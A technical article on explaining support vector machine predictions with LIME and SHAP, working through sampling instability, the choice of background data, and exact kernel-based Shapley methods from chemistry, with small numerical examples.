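LIME ranked the same feature first for the SVM every time, but the rest of the list was close to random. If the first feature is fixed and the other four are drawn at random from the remaining 29, the expected index is 0.19. LIME scored 0.18. The scores for shorter lists also match those expected from random draws almost exactly. A doctor who received the five-feature list would have had no way to tell the one consistent feature from the four nearly random ones.

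This was a single case, and others might look better. For the random forest, the average index for five features was 0.80 over 50 cases, compared with 0.59 for the case in the table. Zhou and colleagues don't explain why the SVM did so badly. They used the default SVM settings and don't mention rescaling the data. If they left the data unscaled, features with large values, such as the area of a tumour's cells, would dominate the RBF kernel's distances. Most other features would then hardly affect the SVM, and LIME's ranking of them would be noise.

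For the machine with 28 unused sensors, noise can put some of those sensors on the list. With 1,000 samples, their coefficients vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The coefficients of pressure and temperature should be 0.056, so the largest of the 28 unused sensors' coefficients will often exceed them.

With only the two original sensors and 5,000 samples, the coefficients at the default width vary by about 0.015 between runs, which no operator would notice. But the two true coefficients are equal, so the sensors' order in the list is random. An operator who always starts with the first sensor listed would check pressure first after some runs and temperature first after others.

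Fixing the random seed makes LIME give the same explanation for a prediction every time. This only hides the instability, because another seed could have produced a different list of features.

A wider kernel usually makes LIME more stable but less local. With 30 features, an average case and a width of 1, the weights are so uneven that 5,000 samples are equivalent to only about 67 equally weighted ones. At the default width of 4.1, they are equivalent to about 4,800, but they cover almost the whole range of the training data. Visani and colleagues likewise found experimentally that stability rose and R² fell as the width increased.

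### Repairs

Researchers have proposed many fixes for LIME. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. They group LIME's problems under locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and point out that solving one can make another worse.

One variant of LIME gives the same explanation every time because it doesn't use random samples. According to Visani and colleagues, it groups the training examples into clusters and fits the linear formula to real examples near the case. The explanation can be poor where there are few training examples. The two-sensor machine is an extreme case, with only four training examples, and a linear fit to them gives both sensors a coefficient of exactly 0.

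S-LIME, the method in the table, keeps the random samples and checks whether there are enough. Each time it adds a feature to the list, it compares the two best candidates and tests whether a new set of samples would be likely to put them in the same order. If not, it draws more. For example, if the test requires a score of 1.64 and the first 1,000 samples give 0.5, the method needs 1,000 × (1.64/0.5)², or about 10,800 samples. For the SVM, Zhou and colleagues had to raise the upper limit to 100,000 samples, ten times the limit for the random forest. Even so, the five-feature list reached only 0.67. When two features matter equally, as pressure and temperature do, no number of samples will settle their order, and the software should report a tie.

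Adding samples also doesn't fix the other faults. At the default width, S-LIME would converge to 0.47 for the alarm, and the formula would still leave more than half of the variance unexplained.

*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) combines the samples with prior knowledge, such as the average explanation of similar cases. The result is a weighted average of the prior and the ordinary LIME coefficients. In their experiments on house-price data, repeated LIME runs agreed poorly with one another when they used fewer than about 200 samples. Adding a prior made the runs more consistent and less dependent on the kernel width, because the prior stays the same across runs and kernel widths.

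Zhao and colleagues admit that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad". For the two-sensor machine, a prior averaged over past cases of all kinds would be close to 0, because high pressure favours an alarm in some cases and opposes it in others. If that prior counted as much as the new samples, it would cut the coefficients for the alarm from 0.47 to about 0.24 in every run.

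To save computing time and energy, Stadler and colleagues replace random samples with points chosen by the statistical theory of experimental design, which is used to find the measurements that give the most information. They worked on models that predict numbers, which suits an SVM's decision value. For the case at (1, 1), four queries at the corners of a small square around it are enough to give both coefficients as exactly 1 every time. But the engineer still has to choose the size of the square, which raises the same problem as choosing the kernel width.

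A more flexible surrogate could represent the product of pressure and temperature that a linear formula misses. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) replaced the linear formula with decision trees that have smooth outputs and tested them on tabular data. It reports that linear surrogates are highly stable but too simple, while more flexible ones fit better but vary more between runs. This seems to contradict the SVM result, where ordinary linear LIME was unstable. The two studies used different models and measured stability in different ways, so stability on one model is a poor guide to stability on another.

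*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) also found that LIME's stability depended strongly on the type of classifier. Stability tended to fall as input sequences got longer, and the correlation between length and stability was −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a tree-based model. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) reported LIME stability scores of 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another tree-based model. LIME's scores were lower than SHAP's.

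None of these 2026 results is for an SVM. An engineer who wants to show LIME explanations to operators therefore has to rerun LIME on their own SVM, with different seeds and at least two LIME kernel widths, and leave out any feature that appears in only some of the runs.

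## Producing a SHAP explanation

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies the game theorist Lloyd Shapley's 1953 rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. SHAP has no kernel width to set, unlike LIME. The engineer instead chooses background data, the reference examples that SHAP uses to fill in features treated as absent. This choice can change the explanation as much as kernel width can in LIME, but it corresponds to something an operator might want to know, which the choice of kernel width does not.

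### Averaging over every order of arrival

SHAP applies Shapley's rule for sharing profit to a model, with features in place of people and the model's output in place of profit. Suppose several people join a project one at a time, and each is paid the amount by which their arrival raises the profit. The payments then depend on the order, since someone may add little alone and a lot once the others are there. Shapley's rule pays each person their average over every possible order.

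The calculation needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. For the alarm at (1, 1), the decision value is f = x₁ · x₂ = 1, and the four training examples serve as background data. When neither reading is known, v is the average decision value of the four examples, which is 0. When only the pressure is known, the decision value is 1 · x₂, which also averages 0 over the four temperatures. Likewise, v is 0 when only the temperature is known. When both are known, v is 1.

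| Order of arrival | Pressure adds | Temperature adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure, then temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature, then pressure | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With d features there are d! orders. In |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them, exactly the features in S come before feature i, where |S| is the number of features in S. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

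where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

For a given value function, this is the only attribution that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the output for the case minus the output with no features known.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same attribution.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
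- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Additivity suits an SVM because the decision value is a sum over support vectors. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) uses additivity in computing exact Shapley values from the kernel. But additivity is also the least intuitively appealing axiom. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Without additivity, other attributions would also satisfy the remaining axioms.

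### Two ways to leave a feature out

An SVM can't compute anything from a case with a missing reading, so the software has to fill the gap. The interventional value function keeps the known features at their values and takes the rest from the background data, whatever the known ones suggest about them:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional value function averages only over cases that share the known values:

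v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two generally agree only if the features are independent. Suppose past readings of pressure and temperature follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.9, and the case to explain has a pressure of 1 and a temperature of 2. Its decision value is 2 and the average over past readings is 0.9, so the attributions must add up to 1.1.

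| Value function | v, pressure known | v, temperature known | Pressure's attribution | Temperature's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 3.6 | −0.8 | 1.9 |

A temperature of 2 usually goes with a pressure of 1.8, which would give a decision value of 3.6. The actual pressure is only 1, and the conditional value function gives it −0.8 because it is lower than expected. Lowering the pressure would bring the decision value closer to zero, but an operator who saw the −0.8 would probably conclude that the pressure counts against the alarm.

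Conditional attributions can also give credit to a sensor that the SVM never uses, such as the unconnected second thermometer that always gives the same reading as the first. With the four training examples, the interventional attributions are 0.5 for pressure, 0.5 for the connected thermometer and 0 for the other. The conditional ones are 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, because either thermometer reveals the temperature. Pressure gets more credit, and the two thermometers together get less than the connected one did alone, although the SVM is the same. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general and note that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree only because one included a redundant feature.

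*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives a starker example. A removal company's hiring model selects every man and no women, regardless of whether they can lift. In the invented data, 90% of applicants are men and none of the women is a good lifter. For a man who lifts well, the conditional attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.05 for lifting. The interventional attributions are 0.10 and 0, which at least expose the discrimination.

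Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function but assumed independent features to make it computable, so their software in effect calculated the interventional value function. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional function is the better choice. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, so an input's effect should be measured by setting it and leaving the others as they were, as the interventional function does. They warn against "improving" SHAP by estimating the conditional function more accurately.

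Critics object that the interventional version, like LIME's sampling, ignores correlations and queries the model about cases that can't happen. With a correlation of 0.9 and a pressure of 1, the temperature is below average in only about 2% of real cases, but the software fills in such a temperature half the time. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others deliberately exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanations looked fair.

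Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that each version has its use. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten with their averages in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is expected because, in a linear model, the interventional attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − average) is exactly the amount by which replacing feature i lowers the log-odds.

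The conditional version did better in their second experiment. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit within each group. That suits someone looking for biological causes. An operator who asks why the SVM sounded the alarm wants to know how the SVM reached its decision, so the interventional version is the better choice, provided the engineer checks how realistic the filled-in cases are.

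### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, finds the attributions by regression instead of going through every order. For an SVM it takes five steps:

1. Compute the decision value of the case, and the average decision value of the background data.
2. Draw subsets of features to treat as known.
3. For each subset, copy the case once per background example and overwrite the other features with that example's values.
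4. Average the SVM's decision values over these copies, which gives v for the subset.
5. Fit a formula with one coefficient per feature, so that the coefficients of the known features plus the background average come as close as possible to v. Force the coefficients to add up to the difference found in step 1.

The fit gives each subset the weight

(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights and all the subsets, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, as Lundberg and Lee proved. The weight is largest for very small and very large subsets. With 30 features, a subset with one known feature counts about 40 million times as much as a subset with 15.

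For the alarm at (1, 1), only two subsets remain, pressure alone and temperature alone, and v is 0 for both. The regression minimises φ₁² + φ₂² while keeping φ₁ + φ₂ = 1, so both coefficients are 0.5. LIME solves a similar regression, but its weights depend on distance and its coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total. Adding 28 unused sensors shrank LIME's coefficients for pressure and temperature to 0.056, but their Shapley values would stay at 0.5, and the unused sensors would each get 0.

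The method requires many SVM evaluations. According to its documentation, the SHAP software uses 2d + 2,048 subsets by default for d features. That covers every subset for up to 11 features, but 30 features have more than a billion subsets, so the software samples 2,108 of them. With 100 background examples, one explanation then takes 210,800 SVM evaluations, about 42 times as many as LIME's default. If the SVM has 500 support vectors, this requires over 100 million kernel calculations. The R package *kernelshap* computes exact values for up to eight features and uses 200 background rows by default.

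Sampling makes the attributions vary between runs, and an engineer can measure how much. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) reports that nearly all the error comes from this variance, which is inversely proportional to the number of samples. The paper suggests stopping once the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. If it is 5% after 1,000 samples, reaching 1% should take about 25,000, because the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of samples.

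They also found an improvement that takes little extra work. Whenever the software draws a subset of features, it should also use the complement, meaning all the features left out. On four datasets, ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples as this version to reach the same accuracy, though none of the tests used an SVM.

Since version 0.47, the SHAP software has by default selected only ten features to receive an attribution. The others show zero even if the SVM uses them, and their share of the fixed total goes to the selected ten. An engineer with more than ten features should change this setting. Otherwise, a zero won't have the meaning given by the dummy axiom.

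The other setting averages the probabilities before converting them to log-odds. With Platt scaling constants A = −2 and B = 0, two background examples with decision values of 0 and 4 have an average decision value of 2, which corresponds to log-odds of 4. Their probabilities are 0.50 and 0.9997, which average to 0.75, or log-odds of only 1.1. Passing the SVM's decision function directly to the software avoids this discrepancy.

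### Choosing the background to match the question

The attributions for the alarm at (1, 1) change completely with the background data, although the SVM and the case never do.

| What the operator wants to know | Background data | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the decision value above average? | All four training examples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Why did it sound here and not in the no-alarm cases? | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
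| Why now, when a minute ago the pressure was low? | (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Why now, when a minute ago the temperature was low? | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |

Merrick and Taly explain that interventional attributions for a set of background examples are the average of the attributions for each example alone. The alarm's attributions are (2, 0) compared with (−1, 1) and (0, 2) compared with (1, −1), which average to the (1, 1) in the second row.

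The remaining two training examples are also alarms. Comparing (1, 1) with itself gives (0, 0). Comparing it with (−1, −1) also gives (0, 0), because the first reading to change lowers the decision value by 2 and the second raises it by 2, in either order. Averaging all four comparisons gives (0.5, 0.5), which matches none of them. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend reporting how much the attributions vary across the background examples, which takes almost no extra computation.

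The average over all four examples is also an odd thing to compare an alarm with. The average decision value is 0, which is on the boundary, and none of the examples has that value. Kumar and colleagues make the more general objection that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and the average output may not belong to any case that could have happened.

For a machine operator, the most natural comparison is the last reading before the alarm. The operator remembers that reading, and using it requires only one SVM evaluation per subset. A loan officer could compare a refused applicant with approved applicants for similar loans, and a fraud analyst could compare a flagged payment with genuine payments by the same customer.

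In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) explained one fraudulent card payment using two backgrounds, one containing only normal payments and the other only fraudulent ones. The explanations of a logistic regression, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier stayed fairly consistent, while those of a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network changed more. The study didn't include an SVM, but an SVM with an RBF kernel is also strongly nonlinear, so its explanations probably depend on the background too.

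A larger background makes SHAP slower. In their timings, SHAP took 23 seconds to explain one decision of the random forest with 600 background payments, and 222 seconds with 4,000. LIME took under 5 seconds. An analyst who has to release or block a payment while the customer waits can't use an explanation that takes nearly four minutes.

The SHAP documentation suggests reducing the background data with k-means, which replaces groups of similar examples with their averages. These averages can misrepresent a carefully chosen background. The average of the two no-alarm examples is (0, 0), whose decision value is 0 instead of −1, and using it as the background reduces the attributions from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). With a curved boundary, the average of several normal cases may not be a normal case. A random selection of real examples is safer, and the engineer can check that their average decision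 value is close to that of the full set.

A background in which almost everyone meets a condition also makes that condition look unimportant. In Merrick and Taly's example of a removal company, a second model hires only men who lift well. For a man who lifts well, the interventional attributions are 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting, although the model requires both. Ninety per cent of the background applicants are men, so being male explains little of the difference between his result and the average. An auditor looking for discrimination should use women as the background.

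Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them with the results. For an operator, the words "compared with the last normal reading" above the numbers could be enough.

### What an attribution of 0.5 leaves open

The attribution of 0.5 for pressure is the average of what pressure adds to the decision value f before and after the temperature is known, and neither of those amounts is 0.5. It does not mean that changing the pressure would change f by 0.5. Lowering the pressure from 1 to 0 reduces f by 1, and lowering it to −1 reduces f from 1 to −1, which stops the alarm.

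A SHAP attribution equals the effect of a specific change only in special cases. With (−1, 1) as the single background example, only the pressure differs, so its attribution of 2 is the effect of changing it from −1 to 1. When several features differ, SHAP averages each feature's effect over the different orders in which the features can be changed. With (−1, −1) as the background example, both readings get an attribution of zero, although changing either one alone would stop the alarm.

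Even the sign of an attribution can mislead. Kumar and colleagues give a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0 when x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the attribution is 2. Since the attribution is positive and 1 is above the average input, a person might expect a higher x to raise the score further, but the score is already at its maximum.

The RBF version of the two-sensor machine (γ = 0.5) behaves the same way. When both readings are 2, SHAP with the four training examples as background gives each reading an attribution of 0.24, while a small rise in either reading lowers the decision value. As with LIME, the positive sign is the useful one here. No kernel width can reverse it, but changing the background to the single example (1, 1) makes both attributions −0.26, because the decision value is lower at (2, 2) than at (1, 1).

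SHAP also can't show which reading is unusual when the model multiplies the readings together. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for any product of independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. If the pressure were 3 standard deviations above usual and the temperature a third of one, the decision value would again be 1 and each reading would get 0.5, though an operator would surely want to look at the pressure first.

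A second number can at least reveal that the readings act together. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, compute an interaction index along with the attributions. For two features it is

v(both) − v(pressure) − v(temperature) + v(neither)

For the alarm at (1, 1), the interaction index is 1 when all four training examples are used as background data, so the whole decision value comes from the combination of the two readings. The index is 0 when only the two no-alarm examples are used, because each differs from the alarm in just one reading. An interaction index of zero therefore doesn't prove that the SVM treats the features separately.

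Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) generalize such examples in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that if the model can be moderately complicated, any method whose attributions satisfy efficiency and additivity, including SHAP, may be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, for example how its output responds to a change in one feature.

The two versions of the machine show how this can happen. At (1, 1), with the four training examples as background, SHAP gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5) for both the quadratic SVM and the RBF SVM, because it evaluates them only at the four corners, where their decision values are identical. But if the pressure rises to 2, the quadratic SVM's decision value rises to 2 and the RBF SVM's falls to 0.69, and nobody could tell from the attributions which will happen.

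The theorem doesn't prove that SHAP fails on any particular SVM, and it doesn't apply to the question of how a case differs from chosen references. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For the quadratic SVM, an engineer could keep the temperature at 1 and try pressures of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The decision values are also 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. These four evaluations show that the alarm stops once the pressure falls below usual, which KernelSHAP could not show even with thousands of samples.

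### Credit for features that don't matter

The dummy axiom guarantees a SHAP value of zero for a feature that the model never uses, but not for one that it uses in other cases and ignores in the case being explained. Amoukou and Brunel show this using independent features and a model that applies one linear formula when a switch feature is negative and another when it is positive.

Suppose a machine has two equally common modes, and the decision value equals the pressure in mode A and the vibration in mode B. In mode A, with a vibration of 2 and an average of 0, the vibration still gets an attribution of 0.5. This is because half of the possible orders for adding features add the vibration before the mode, when there is still an even chance that the vibration matters. The operator might therefore inspect a part that played no role in the alarm.

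Their alternative groups cases in which the same features matter, then measures how much worse the predictions in each group become when a model can't use a feature. This explains a type of case rather than a single decision. For the machine, using only mode A cases as background would also solve the problem, but the engineer would need to know about the modes beforehand.

A harsher criticism is that Shapley values can misrepresent which features are relevant. A set of feature values that guarantees the class is called a sufficient reason, and a feature is irrelevant if removing it from any sufficient reason leaves that guarantee intact. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents classifiers for which irrelevant features get non-zero Shapley values while relevant ones get zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no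 functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

Even for a linear SVM, SHAP can give an irrelevant feature a larger attribution, in absolute value, than the feature that determines the class. Take the SVM from Rocha Filho and colleagues, f = −0.8x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.05, where both features stay between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 0.0526 and x₂ = 0.3, the value of x₁ alone guarantees the positive class, so x₂ is irrelevant. But if both features average 0.5, SHAP gives x₁ an attribution of 0.36 and x₂ one of −0.40.

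A defender of SHAP can answer that −0.40 is correct because x₂ is 0.2 below its average, which lowers the decision value by 0.4. This attribution describes the decision value, while relevance concerns the class. Explaining the class instead helps, although x₂ still gets a nonzero attribution. If the output is 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative one, and the features are independent and evenly spread over their ranges, the attributions become 0.18 for x₁ and −0.006 for x₂.

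Later criticism is narrower. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the value function, not to Shapley's averaging. *The Explanation Game* (2025), which shares its title with the paper by Merrick and Taly, proposes a replacement based on whether the known features are sufficient for the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) requires a corrected score to be zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the simplest version of the replacement, v is 1 if the known features guarantee the class and 0 if they don't. For the linear SVM, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. For the alarm at (1, 1), neither reading alone guarantees the alarm, so each gets 0.5.

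These corrected scores are the same for a borderline alarm at (0.01, 0.01) and a severe one at (3, 3), and users can't tell from them why the alarm sounded now and not a minute ago. With an RBF kernel, the software would also have to search all permitted values of the unknown features to establish a guarantee. A small change in the permitted values can also break a guarantee and change the scores. If x₂ could go down to −0.01, they would change from 1 and 0 to 0.5 each.

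Another correction changes the value function to account for how features affect one another in the real world. If high pressure heats the machine, then treating the pressure as known should also change the temperatures that the software fills in. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does this with a causal model of the features, so that a feature also gets credit for its effects through other features. A technician tracing the origin of a fault might find this more useful than an explanation of the SVM alone. But someone has to supply the causal model, and if it has the direction of cause and effect wrong, the technician may look for the fault in the wrong place.

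## Computing explanations from the SVM's own kernel

KernelSHAP uses only the SVM's outputs, so with 30 features it has to sample from more than a billion subsets. An RBF kernel makes the sampling unnecessary. Squared distance is a sum over features, so the kernel is a product with one factor for each feature:

K(x, z) = exp(−γ(x₁ − z₁)²) · exp(−γ(x₂ − z₂)²) · …

Each feature's factor is 1 if the two examples agree on that feature, and it falls towards 0 as their values for it diverge. Because each feature has its own factor, an engineer can calculate exact Shapley values from the support vectors and their weights.

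### Exact values from a product

PKeX-Shapley, the method of Mohammadi and colleagues, works for any kernel that is a product of this kind. It treats a feature as absent by replacing its factor with 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each support vector, compute the factors k₁, k₂, … for the case to explain.
2. Adding feature j to a set S changes the similarity by (kⱼ − 1) times the product of the factors in S.
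3. Sets of the same size have the same Shapley weight, so add up their products together. For three features, leaving out the first, multiply out (1 + k₂s)(1 + k₃s) = 1 + (k₂ + k₃)s + k₂k₃s². The coefficient of s covers the sets with one feature, and that of s² covers the set with two.
4. Multiply the results by the support vector's weight and label, and sum over all support vectors.

Multiplying out the brackets one at a time takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the number of features, whereas the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The method also reuses partial products, so it computes the attributions of all the features in one pass. In a test on a Gaussian process, whose output has the same form as an SVM's, an explanation took about 5 milliseconds with 30 features and 2.7 seconds with 1,000.

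For the alarm at (1, 1) in the RBF version of the two-sensor machine (γ = 0.5), the four support vectors contribute as follows.

| Support vector (pressure, temperature) | Label | Similarity to (1, 1) | Pressure | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 0.02 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.16 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.14 | 1.16 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

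Pressure gains 1.16 because its value differs from the pressure in one of the no-alarm examples, and loses 0.66 because its value differs from the pressure in the other alarm. The totals are the same as SHAP's when the four training examples are used as background.

In general the two methods differ, because PKeX-Shapley has no background data. It leaves out a reading by setting its kernel factor to 1, which amounts to assuming that the reading matches every support vector, and no real reading could do that. The engineer doesn't have to justify a choice of background data, but the operator can't use the method to find out why the alarm sounded now and not a minute ago.

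The same polynomial method also works if the missing factor comes from a background example, such as the last normal reading, instead of being set to 1, because the similarity is still a product. An engineer could therefore calculate exact interventional SHAP values for an RBF SVM by computing them for each background example and averaging the results.

### Two methods from chemistry

Chemists developed exact methods for SVMs earlier, but only for yes-or-no features. They often describe a molecule by a fingerprint, a long list of zeros and ones that shows which small structures it contains. *Calculation of exact Shapley values for support vector machines with Tanimoto kernel* (Feldmann and Bajorath, 2022) introduced SVETA for the Tanimoto kernel, which is common in chemistry. This kernel divides the number of features that two molecules share by the number that at least one of them has.

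SVERAD computes exact Shapley values for the RBF kernel. In *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023) observed that when features are coded as zeros and ones, the squared distance between two molecules is the number of features on which they differ. All features that both molecules have therefore get one value, all features that only one has get another, and features that neither has get 0. The software only has to count the features in the first two groups, and its running time grows at most with the square of the number of features.

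To test SVERAD, the researchers trained an RBF SVM and a random forest to recognise compounds that bind to the adenosine A3 receptor, a protein. The data contained 287 active compounds and 287 others chosen at random, described by 5,487 features. The researchers trained the models on half the compounds. On the other half, the SVM classified 93% correctly and the forest 92%. They then compared KernelSHAP's values for each model with exact ones, which came from SVERAD for the SVM and from TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, for the forest.

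| Model | Exact method | Median correlation with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, RBF kernel | SVERAD | 0.120 |
| SVM, Tanimoto kernel | SVETA | 0.682 |
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | 0.994 |

The Tanimoto figure is from the 2022 study, which used the same 287 active compounds. Mastropietro and colleagues concluded that KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values badly for SVMs and that chemists need the exact ones. But Shapley values are exact only for a particular value function, and SVERAD and KernelSHAP use different ones. Poor approximation is therefore not the whole explanation, and this conclusion alone is not enough reason for an engineer to stop using KernelSHAP on RBF SVMs.

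### Different definitions of an absent feature

The paper's small example shows this. It compares two molecules, encoded as 10010 and 10111 over five possible features. They share two features, both lack one, and differ on the other two. With γ = 0.5, the kernel value is exp(−1), or 0.368.

SVERAD sets the value of the empty set, in which no feature is known, to 0. Under PKeX-Shapley's removal rule, this value is 1 because every factor is 1. SHAP fills in the first molecule's missing features from background data, in which we assume each feature is present in half of the molecules, independently of the others. We calculate all the values below exactly, without sampling.

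| | SVERAD | PKeX-Shapley | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the empty set | 0 | 1 | 0.334 |
| Each shared feature | 0.25 | 0 | 0.079 |
| Each differing feature | −0.066 | −0.316 | −0.101 |
| Feature that both lack | 0 | 0 | 0.079 |
| Sum over all five features | 0.368 | −0.632 | 0.033 |

SVERAD's values have a correlation of only 0.78 with SHAP's, although neither set contains any error. PKeX-Shapley's values happen to correlate perfectly with SHAP's here, but they may not once the contributions of many support vectors are added together.

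SVERAD differs from PKeX-Shapley by adding the same bonus to every feature that at least one of the molecules has. The bonus is 1 divided by the number of such features, or 0.25 here. In a whole SVM, each support vector's bonus is multiplied by its weight and label. Every feature in the explained compound receives the bonus from every support vector, so all the compound's features get the same total. This total tends to be positive if the compound has more in common with the active support vectors. SVERAD therefore spreads some of the support it attributes to a compound's features equally over all of them, whether they matter or not.

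The bonus also depends on how someone coded the data. If the zeros and ones in the example are swapped, the molecules still differ on two features and the kernel value stays at 0.368. But they now share only one feature, which gets 0.333, and each differing feature gets +0.017 instead of −0.066. "Present" and "absent" have a natural meaning for molecules, but an engineer could just as well code a machine's door switch with "open" as 1 or as 0, and the operator's explanation shouldn't depend on that choice. PKeX-Shapley gives the same values either way.

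The Tanimoto kernel needs a convention for the empty set, because with no features the similarity is 0 divided by 0. The RBF kernel doesn't need one, because examples with no known differences are at distance 0 and have a similarity of 1. Mastropietro and colleagues set the value of the empty set to 0 to follow the usual form of Shapley's theory. Mohammadi and colleagues also get 0, but by subtracting the same constant from every set's value, which leaves the attributions unchanged.

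### How much of the gap is approximation error

Feldmann and Bajorath recognised in 2022 that filling in a feature from background data probably affects the result differently from leaving it out entirely, as SVETA does. The later papers put more weight on poor approximation, but several of their results suggest that the definition matters more.

In a test of SVERAD on random lists of only 15 features, SHAP's mean correlation with the exact SVERAD values was just 0.72. Fifteen features have only 32,768 subsets, so sampling should be fairly accurate. The different definitions of SVERAD and SHAP values alone produce a gap of about this size. For two lists that share four features, differ on seven and both lack four, the exact SVERAD and SHAP values have a correlation of 0.83 if γ = 1 and the background is half zeros and half ones.

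For the random forest with the same 5,487 features, KernelSHAP's values almost perfectly matched the exact ones from TreeSHAP, which uses the same definition. The forest may have been easier to explain, though, because forests tend to rely on fewer features.

The 0.12 probably reflects mainly a difference of definition, and the strongest evidence for this comes from comparing the two models. KernelSHAP's values for the SVM had a median correlation of 0.758 with TreeSHAP's exact values for the forest. Random errors would normally weaken such a correlation. If KernelSHAP's errors were unrelated to the forest's values, its correlation with the SVM's exact SHAP values must have been at least about 0.76, which is too high for values that were mostly noise.

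Some sampling error surely remains. Mohammadi and colleagues measured it properly by giving both methods the same value function, on RBF support vector models that predict numbers. With 50 features, the features' relative errors totaled more than 9 after 200 sampled subsets, more than 1 after 10,000, and about 0.05 after 100,000. A total of 1 averages 2% per feature, which would hardly change what an operator sees. With thousands of features, the error could be much larger.

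To separate the two causes, researchers would have to compare KernelSHAP with exact interventional values for the same SVM. The chemistry studies didn't do this, and until someone does, the 0.12 is a poor reason to reject KernelSHAP for a machine with 30 sensors.

The same confusion can affect comparisons between models. In *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, Siemers and Bajorath (2023) trained 5,040 models to tell apart compounds for different proteins. With enough training data, SVMs and forests made almost identical predictions, but the exact values suggested that the SVMs relied mainly on features that a compound had, while the forests also used features it lacked. The SVM values came from SVETA and the forest values from TreeSHAP, so the models and the definitions of the values both differed. SVETA assigns zero contribution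 to a feature that the compound and a support vector both lack, which could have produced part of the contrast.

### Ten more targets

*Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten proteins. Each protein had between 1,305 and 3,858 active compounds and an equal number of random ones, and each compound had 2,048 features. The models were again very accurate. KernelSHAP agreed closely with TreeSHAP for the forests (correlation 0.97), but neither SVERAD nor SVETA agreed well with KernelSHAP for the SVMs.

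The explanations also differed in length. Fewer than 20% of the features accounted for 90% of the total attribution in KernelSHAP's explanations, compared with about 60% of the features in SVERAD's. A list of the top five sensors would therefore leave out much more of a SVERAD explanation.

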